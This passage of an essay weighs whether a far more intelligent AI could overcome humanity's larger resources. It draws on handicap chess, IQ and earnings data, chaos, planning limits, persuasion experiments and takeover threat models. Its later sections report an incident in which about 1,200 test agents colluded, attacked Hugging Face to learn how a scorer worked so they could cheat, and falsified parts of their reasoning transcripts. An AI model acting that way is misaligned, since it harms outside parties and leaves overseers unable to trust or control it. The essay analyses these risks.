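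Later that year the developers began to train Leela for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the method. Leela played without a knight against another program that imitated strong human players, and the developers used those games to adjust Leela's neural network. In an unofficial match at 15 minutes a side, the new version won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The best earlier result against grandmasters at those odds was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by the program Komodo Dragon.

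In the table below, "3 min + 2 s" means the human had three minutes for the whole game, plus two seconds for each move.

| Date | Missing from Leela's side | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, before odds training | Knight | Fast games | David Navara | Lost 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Fast games | Awonder Liang | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
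| May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| June 2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players | Won 22–9 |
| Reported March 2026 | Queen, for the human's knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura was ranked second in the world, according to The Spectator's report on the match in May. He won the first game and drew two others, but lost the remaining thirteen, ten of them in a row. Other players from the world's top 50 had done much worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura expected a rook to make a bigger difference than it did. Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen.

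*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published by Leela Chess Zero, describes the slow games behind the rating of 2321, which were played at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025. The players competed for prize money, in person and at real boards, so they had a reason to try hard and little chance to cheat. Leela played up to 12 of them at once on one home computer. Lichess grades human play by comparing it with Stockfish's choices. Nobody who scored below 97% won a rook-odds game, and some players who scored over 90% lost. Of the 17 rook-odds players, 12 were aged between 12 and 23. Young players often improve faster than their official ratings do, so Leela may have performed somewhat above 2321.

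For the queen-for-knight games, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, against players who included several International Masters, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. More than 400 further games followed before Xiong, an American grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. On his first day, he lost more games than he won. The runner-up, Felix Xie, finished behind, 25 to 32, and nobody else came close. A similar challenge, with Leela starting without either knight, opened on 21 March 2026.

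Results from public games are less reliable than these matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an online analysis of games at many handicaps, gives reasons why its figures may overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning move to a harder setting or stop, while people who keep losing find it interesting and continue. Many also play as fast as Leela when they don't need to, and players may give up too soon because the games don't affect their ratings.

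titotal's basic point still holds, because Leela still loses if its handicap is big enough. In the discussion below that analysis, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela on about the tenth attempt when it played without bishops or knights. But strong players now need a much bigger handicap than they used to. According to Leela Chess Zero, a person now needs to be close to International Master level to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. In 2023, a casual player with the same advantage won nine games out of ten, though against a different program and under looser conditions.

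### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

Leela did not achieve this by becoming much better at ordinary chess. The developers changed what it expects of its opponent.

Stockfish evaluates each move as if the opponent will always find the best reply. This works well in a level game but poorly when Stockfish is a queen down, because nearly every move then loses against perfect replies, and the program has little basis for choosing the one that would give a person the most trouble. Suppose one move loses slowly whatever the opponent does, while another loses at once to a single obscure reply but wins against all others. A program that guards against the best reply chooses the slow loss, even though the second move would win six games out of ten if human opponents found the obscure reply four times in ten.

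Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the principle with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks each option with equal probability can't be exploited, but gains no advantage over an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time beats that opponent, but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

In odds games Leela avoids exchanges, even when it has to retreat to a worse square, and steers towards pawn arrangements few people have experience with. Avoiding exchanges applies the reasoning behind titotal's plan to the side with fewer pieces, since being behind by 9 points to 8 is less serious than being behind by 5 to 4. Kaufman reports that the trained versions are also far better than normal programs at giving odds to other programs that learned from human games. Leela therefore does well against any opponent that makes the kinds of mistakes people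 make, even one that doesn't get tired or nervous.

An experiment in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) isolates the effect of these expectations. Programs like Leela choose a move by exploring thousands of possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that have looked best so far for each side. The longer such a program calculates, the better the replies it expects from its opponent. After enough calculation, it finds the refutation of every trap and stops setting traps.

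Joshi's method lets the program keep improving its own moves but not the opponent's. After a set number of trials in a position where the opponent is to move, the method freezes the proportions in which the program has tried each reply. If the limit is five trials, and three went to one reply and two to another, the program then assumes the opponent plays the first reply 60% of the time and the second 40%, even if deeper calculation shows the second to be a terrible mistake.

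Joshi tested both methods without a queen, against the same opponent each time.

| Positions examined per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Giving the program 25 times as much calculation made it play worse with the ordinary search, but improved its result from 58% to 82% with Joshi's search. The network was good enough in both cases, but the extra calculation helped only when the program had a realistic model of its opponent. In online games against humans, switching to Joshi's search raised the program's rating by around 150 points.

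An opponent that is both very capable and well informed about human error can recover from larger disadvantages than one that merely plays well, so the analogy with wider conflicts is less comforting than titotal's games suggested. Leela may also have room to improve. It learned from a model of strong human players in general, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that it could in principle study one person's past games and predict that person's mistakes.

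A program that plays for mistakes can itself be exploited. Joel Benjamin, who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for its match with Kasparov, won his first two games against Leela by locking the pawns together so that neither side could easily break through, as VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports. Chess programs have long found such positions difficult. A Colombian amateur who posted his games beneath Kaufman's report closed the position completely, then moved his king back and forth between two squares until Leela repeated its own moves and the game was a draw. He drew five of fourteen games at rook odds this way and lost the other nine. This can work for a side that only has to avoid losing, but it depends on the rule that allows a draw when positions repeat.

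### What time is worth

The same handicap produces very different results depending on how long the human has to think. At rook odds with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against members of the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. That score corresponds to a rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, where the players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, Leela's rating at the same odds was 2321.

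The Leela Chess Zero tournament report puts the difference at about 600 points, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for how much better people play in slow games than in blitz. This suggests that time matters even more when one side is ahead on pieces, but the larger figure may be due to who was playing. Leela often allows an early draw if the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept it while stronger ones play on and frequently lose. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490.

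Even a little extra time helps the human players. At queen-for-knight odds, Leela performed over a hundred points better in the faster games than in those with 3 minutes plus a second a move, though the humans had also had more practice before the slower games. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added over a minute to the humans' three minutes. Kaufman thinks Nakamura and Leela would be about evenly matched at knight odds if Nakamura had 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. Nakamura lost 14–2 at a shorter time limit, which put him about 340 points behind by the Elo formula.

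Extra time helps the player with more pieces because Leela can win only if that player makes a mistake. Leela keeps the position complicated until the human overlooks something, and people overlook less when they have time to check. The extra time let the Jerusalem players use more of the skill they already had, whereas decades of war taught the Mapuche a new skill, fighting on horseback.

These figures measure only how much extra time helps the human. Leela moved at blitz speed in every format, and against Benjamin it examined 20,000 positions per move and replied almost at once, according to Naphth (2025), in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*. With the older search, more time would not have helped Leela. Joshi's results suggest that it now might, so a contest that gave both sides hours to plan could be less favourable to the humans than Jerusalem was.

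### Why a chessboard is a poor battlefield

Chess understates the value of resources in at least one basic way. Each side moves one piece at a time, so a player with an extra queen gets no extra moves, whereas an army twice the size of its enemy can attack in two places at once. The chess handicaps are also small compared with what a new AI might face. An extra queen gives the human 30% more material and no way to cut Leela's power, but titotal imagines the world's militaries combined against a machine that still depends on people for its electricity and computers.

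Consulting a chess program would be the best defence available, and the obvious one in a real conflict, but tournament rules forbid it. Lichess notes that many of the retreats and odd pawn moves that work against people would fail against a program of Leela's own strength. A person with an extra queen and an ordinary chess program would therefore beat Leela easily. Titotal similarly suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a much more intelligent one they can't. This works only if the helper is reliable and good enough to recognise what the stronger side is planning.

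Other omissions from chess favor the less skilled player. Both players can see every piece and know that they are playing. Leela can't hide a rook, copy itself to gain extra moves, invent a new piece or persuade its opponent's pieces to switch sides. It can add to its own material only by promoting a pawn. A commenter on titotal's essay objected that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak, and that people might learn of the contest only when it was already decided.

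Titotal thinks that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent party. That seems likely for technology but less clear for secrecy and betrayal. Defenders can also keep secrets, such as how they monitor an AI system and how they would shut it down. In Mexico, the Spanish, who brought steel, gained most from betrayals among their enemies, but they were nearly destroyed when the people of the capital turned on them.

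The humans who did best against Leela had also practiced a lot, whereas Soares expects a superintelligence to allow no second attempt. Xiong said playing many very fast games against the version without a queen had helped him win the prize. One player in the discussion of the public data needed about 70 games at queen odds to reach an even score.

The amount of material that skill can make up for is therefore specific to chess, and even there it has changed greatly since 2023. Chess also allows play far better than the best humans can manage, which other tasks may not. Programs have improved faster at handicap chess than at ordinary chess, where they already draw most of their games with one another. Kaufman recalls in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (2025) that the developers first expected one version to be a fair match for a certain class of player when it gave up a knight. By July 2025 it was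 beating the same class of player heavily while giving up both knights.

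## Where more intelligence stops helping

An intelligence gap can give power only through tasks that have some headroom, which is the amount by which it is possible to outperform the best humans. Chess has headroom because even world champions play far from perfectly, so programs can beat them. At tic-tac-toe, which has none, a superintelligence could only draw with a careful ten-year-old.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence would find "ample headroom" for improvement almost everywhere. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom, but she considers the question open and thinks the answer varies by task. People already solve Rubik's cubes about as reliably as anyone could, and she puts the fork at 95% as good as it can be. Other tasks, such as forecasting the weather far ahead, are so complex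 that better performance soon becomes impossible.

Grace expects much more room to improve on human performance where thinking speed limits it, or where people use poor methods. Most people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so even before calculators existed, someone could have predicted that machines would beat them at arithmetic. She notices that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, and a mind built for the subject might do much better.

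Competitive tasks are a special case because a small advantage helps however skilled the competitors already are. A slightly better lawyer wins more cases, but if both sides hire better lawyers, the verdicts stay much the same. An AI could therefore beat people at such a task, which would be enough in a struggle for power, even if it got no more out of the task than people ever did.

The weaker party can sometimes shift a contest to a task where more intelligence doesn't help. If a spy encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, keeps the key secret and never reuses it, no codebreaker can read the message, because every message of that length is equally possible. But in the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some of its key pages twice, and that mistake eventually let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

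### Ability and power among people

Grace gives evidence for Chollet's point that exceptionally high IQs don't bring exceptional power. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people they represent. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, "isn't a major force in the world".

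Her earnings figures match those of a 2007 American study by the economist Jay Zagorsky, who found no clear link between IQ and wealth. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at an IQ equivalent of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

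In a 2021 analysis of more than 48,000 people in Britain and the United States, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris found no level above which extra ability stopped helping. The two results are compatible, because a person's prospects can keep improving with ability even if luck and family background largely decide who reaches the very top.

Sweden's military tests also provide better evidence about politicians. The figures below cover only men and come from work by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, as reproduced by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022).

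| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

A score 0.7 standard deviations above the mean is higher than that of about three quarters of men. Doctors score higher still, partly because medical schools select students by their grades.

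Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. That test is too strict. Suppose leaders are the most successful 0.1% of people, and ability correlates with success at r. In a simple statistical model, the leaders' average ability would then be about 3.4r standard deviations above the mean. Even a strong correlation of 0.5 would put their average only 1.7 standard deviations above it. If the chief executives of large firms count as that 0.1%, their score of 0.85 standard deviations above the mean implies a correlation of about 0.25, with ability accounting for only about 6% of the differences in success.

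The evidence from earnings and office therefore supports Grace's claim that ability is a modest factor in power among people. Mensa adds very little evidence, because most people who could join never do, and its members share no aim that power would help them achieve.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, that differences between people are weak evidence about a much better mind, applies here too. Nobody knows whether the correlation of 0.25 between ability and success holds far outside the human range. If it did, each extra standard deviation of ability would add a quarter of a standard deviation of success, so a mind 20 standard deviations above the mean in ability would be five above it in success. About one person in 3.5 million is that successful, which is more than two thousand people alive today, and none of them rules the world. But IQ tests only rank people against one another, so it isn't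 even clear what 20 standard deviations would mean.

Grace rejects this kind of reply because she thinks the human range is wide. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 rating points, and the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at perhaps 400 to 2,800. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and first beat the world champion in 1997. But much of the difference between human players comes from practice, so it reflects knowledge as well as ability, and it doesn't show how much room there is above the best humans. The reply is therefore sound, but it only means that data on humans can't rule out a large effect, not that the effect exists.

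Grace also knows of no reason why greater intelligence should eventually win out over greater resources. The outcome depends on how much faster the more intelligent side can grow. Suppose Charlotte starts with 1% of the world's resources and the less intelligent David has the other 99%. If her resources grow by 20% a year and his by 5%, she overtakes him after about 34 years. If hers grow by only 6%, she overtakes him after about 485 years.

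### Errors that multiply

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the present soon ruins a prediction. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified pinball machine in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 centimetres.

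If the ball arrives a small distance e to one side of its predicted path, it hits the disk's curved edge at a point where the angle of the surface differs by at least e/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is at least 2Le/R from its predicted position. With Heninger's measurements, that is five times the original error. After N bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5^N.

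An error the width of an atom in the ball's position grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, by which point nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Someone who knows the position to a hundredth of a millimetre can predict nearly five bounces. Measuring it 100,000 times more finely, to the width of an atom, adds only about seven. Each further bounce would require a measurement five times finer again, and quantum mechanics limits this, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A superintelligence could build better cameras than people, but it would face the same limit.

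Weather forecasters have a similar problem. A 2019 study led by Fuqing Zhang estimated that cutting the errors in today's starting measurements to a tenth would extend useful forecasts of daily weather by up to five days, and that the limit is about two weeks. AI has improved forecasts within that limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute, beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested.

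But an agent can often get what it wants without predicting far ahead. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, so they mostly avoid the disks that make its path unpredictable. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually consists of avoiding unpredictable situations. A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that a capable AI would make plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

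An agent can also correct errors before they grow. If a player could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to a twentieth of a millimetre before the player removed most of it, so the player would need to predict only one bounce ahead. Chaos even makes such steering easier, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet that was not part of its original mission.

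This kind of steering requires frequent observations and the ability to keep intervening. NASA had both, but an AI trying to steer an economy or a war would lose control if people cut its connections. It might also reveal itself by intervening so often. Chaos also limits defenders, who can't predict far ahead either.

### Long plans

Barak and Edelman apply the same reasoning to strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But the further ahead anyone looks, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a rule of thumb, so they expect extra intelligence to help an engineer more than a chief executive. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. A takeover would require plans that run for years, and the people resisting it would have their own AI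 tools.

They also argue that long-term planners are hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, it learns little from attempts that fail early. With a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, about 35% of attempts survive ten steps, but only 0.5% survive fifty.

AI systems have since become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer times.

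This growth counts against the idea that long tasks are too hard to train for, but it is weaker evidence about strategy. METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose results can be scored immediately, so Barak and Edelman would class even a two-day task as short-term. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that the length of task AI could complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to 2,000, about a working year, in a little over two years. A system that could do a year's engineering could keep to a long plan. It might still be no better than a person at choosing a company's strategy, a choice nobody can judge until years later.

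The line between engineers and leaders is also less clear than Barak and Edelman suggest. A commenter on their essay pointed out that science depends on long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't clear the approach would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof about twenty years later.

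A good long-term strategy doesn't always need a long forecast, because money, allies and computing power are useful in most possible futures. Small advantages can also compound. If a firm gains 2% on an equal rival with each of a hundred decisions, it ends up about seven times as large. But a human chief executive with AI engineers could make many of the same gains. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest if people have such tools and can trust them.

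### Experiments, factories and supplies

Even an excellent plan takes time to carry out. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. A million-fold increase in the speed of thinking makes a project only about ten times faster if thinking takes up nine tenths of the time, and only about twice as fast if it takes up half.

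Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the intervening months, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved very little time. Grace expects AI to speed up science most where thinking was the main bottleneck, and cites medicine as a field where it wasn't.

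The formula leaves out the possibility that a better thinker would need fewer experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts protein shapes that can each take a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned to do this from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over about five decades. A superintelligence might learn more from the same data, but it could not learn facts that the data don't contain.

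Factories are also slow to build. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. TSMC's most advanced chips require machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. To have its own chip supply, an AI would have to reproduce much of this industry or get people to run it.

The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that an AI's power depends on its surroundings. A small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London might achieve little. Today, an AI could rent computers fairly anonymously and deal with people who had never met it in person. Physical bottlenecks would therefore slow an AI that had to build its own industry much more than one that could use ours. The essay assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can improve itself only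 slightly, and that it persuades people no better than the best con artist. It still finds plausible dangers from speed, memory and planning alone. It also argues that people can improve their odds in a conflict with an AI by making society more resilient.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

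They concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. They thought a pathogen could plausibly cause extinction, although an attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but that deliberate geoengineering to make the planet uninhabitable might. In their view, human extinction by any of these routes would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident.

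The team also found that an AI could succeed only if it aimed at extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding its plans, and kept operating once there were no people to support it. The study shows how much an attacker would have to do besides think of a plan. But it covers only three methods, so it can't rule out an easier one.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about the dangers of AI, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control without killing everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once in control, the group argues, an AI could cause human extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

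The objection is right that controlling people is easier than eliminating them. But the Rotterdam figures make control look too easy, because a German army had already invaded and killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers. Germany also had troops to occupy the country afterwards, whereas an AI would need people or robots for that.

An AI in control of people could rely on them to keep the power stations and factories running, but this dependence would give them some power over the AI. Dutch railway workers kept the trains running under the German occupation until September 1944, when they went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railway staff and blocked food shipments to the western cities, which contributed to a famine that winter. The occupation lasted until May 1945.

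## Applying the questions to AI

At the start of a conflict, an AI system would be running on computers that people own, a handicap none of the conquerors had. It would also have advantages they lacked, such as being able to grow in number as fast as someone can start new copies. The seven questions help sort these differences by which side they favour.

### What exactly would the gap be?

Cortés needed two interpreters to talk to Moctezuma, and he learned how the Aztec empire worked while marching through it. An AI trained on humanity's writing starts with its opponents' languages, laws, history and much of their science. This favours the AI, but less than it first seems to, because people wrote the text it learned from and can still read it. The Mexica, by contrast, could not make the steel that the Spaniards had. Written knowledge does give an AI something to build on, which Alice, the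 stone-age genius, lacked. To get ahead of humanity as a whole, though, it would have to combine that knowledge better than people do or make discoveries of its own.

The rest of the gap would be in intelligence. The argument usually treats intelligence as one quantity, with gorillas low on the scale, people higher and a superintelligence far above both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score is arbitrary.

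Suppose an AI scores 10 at programming and 2 at repairing machinery, while an engineer scores 4 and 6. If both skills count equally, the AI averages 6 and the engineer 5. If repairs count double, the AI averages 4.7 and the engineer 5.3.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. For example, a normally reliable image-recognition program can mislabel a photograph that someone has altered in ways no human eye can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer critics who take such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing by comparing the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people are stupid.

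If they are right, the claim that an AI could be as far above humans as humans are above gorillas has no exact meaning. But a system could still become dangerous in one field while failing at simple tasks in another, so anyone who waits for AI to match people in every field before taking precautions may wait too long.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with critics that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. They reply that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

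This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting the scale removes the danger. Chimpanzees beat toddlers at using a stick, and that has never helped them against humans. A party can win without leading at everything, as long as it leads in the abilities that decide the contest. But the reply does not show which abilities would decide a contest with AI, or that AI will lead in them.

### What else would each side have?

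AI is easy to copy, which gives it an advantage, and an incident in July 2026 showed what many copies can do together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had started tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

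One agent did much of the organising and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. This supports Grace's view that power comes largely from cooperation, and suggests that groups of AIs can cooperate without people arranging it.

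The agents were also badly wrong about their own situation. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, included some impossible tasks by mistake, and many of the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. They believed that the test's scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Hundreds of agents shared the mistake, and adding more did not correct it. This is a strong example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

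An AI without a body can also act through people, as the Spaniards did through their allies. How much it could do this way depends partly on how well it persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

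| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by four points.

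The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI therefore seems to have won mostly by saying more, and there is little sign that it had found a more powerful method of persuasion.

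In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

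Giving up a few pence is a much smaller step than helping an AI take power. The participants were also paid to chat with a stranger, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. However, an AI looking for accomplices would need only a few, so average effects may understate the danger. If one person in a thousand agreed to do something seriously harmful, an AI that approached 100,000 people would find 100 helpers, though the other 99,900 would have a chance to report it.

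Humans have an advantage that no gorilla or Aztec ruler had, because they make their opponent. They choose how to train an AI, can test it before releasing it and can often read the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts were imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those that METR evaluated.

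People also own the computers and supply the electricity, so they can switch AI agents off, which nobody could do to a Spanish army. Activity among the agents fell after many of their runs ended on 12 July, although METR doesn't know why so many ended then. But the ability to switch a machine off belongs to its owner, who may not be the one under attack. Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents at their source because it didn't know whose they were. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI publicly identified them as its own five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

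### People with AI of their own

Comparing an AI with unaided people may exaggerate the gap. Grace argues that the right comparison is with people who have the best AI tools available. In 2022, an AI making art on its own initiative would have been much faster than a 2015 artist, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using the new image generators. If people keep getting tools about as capable as the most capable independent AI, that AI may never have an overwhelming lead in the tasks that matter most.

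Grace allows that an independent AI would keep some advantages. People may have no equivalent tool if training a sufficiently capable system always produces something that pursues its own goals. An AI that knows the final goal can also fit every step to it. And a skill in one's own head is more convenient than a tool. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who doesn't bother to get out a calculator, but anyone can take the time to use one for a large financial decision. Grace therefore expects independent AI to do best in fast-moving situations, and people with tools to keep up in large, slow tasks such as advanced science.

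The persuasion experiments fit her argument. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not send text written by AI. A debater who could forward the AI's messages would have been as persuasive as the AI. The results therefore show what AI can do against unaided people, but not what happens when both sides have it.

Hugging Face's defence is a better test, because both sides used AI in a real attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually take days. They fixed the weakness that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The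 attackers had reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data.

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked analysis of the evidence because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. How well people can defend themselves with AI depends on the AI they have ready when an attack begins.

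Defenders can also use AI before anyone attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, tried several leading models on a test copy of a live system with its defences in place. AISI reports that every model found problems worth fixing.

The main objection to Grace is that the person may become the slow part of the team. Reading one of the AI's 294-word messages takes over a minute, so a debater who checked each message before forwarding it would lose most of the AI's speed. Chess went through a similar change. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against rivals who included grandmasters with programs of their own. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom adds anything useful.

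The investigators at OpenAI had this problem too. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and far too little time to read them, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. People who check everything their AI does will fall behind, so they have to trust it to keep up. If the defenders' AI is trustworthy, they lose little by letting it act without them. Grace counts untrustworthiness as a handicap for AI, because people will avoid giving important jobs to systems they can't verify, but the same doubt applies to the AI that defends them.

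A decisive advantage also has to hold against rival AIs. In July 2026 AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best private models at hacking by less than they had in 2025, when the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the downloadable models might not match the latest jumps in private ones. A short lag makes it harder for one system to get far ahead of all the others, though it also gives more attackers capable tools. Rival AIs also protect people only if they don't join forces. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the intruders in July ran on at least two different OpenAI models.

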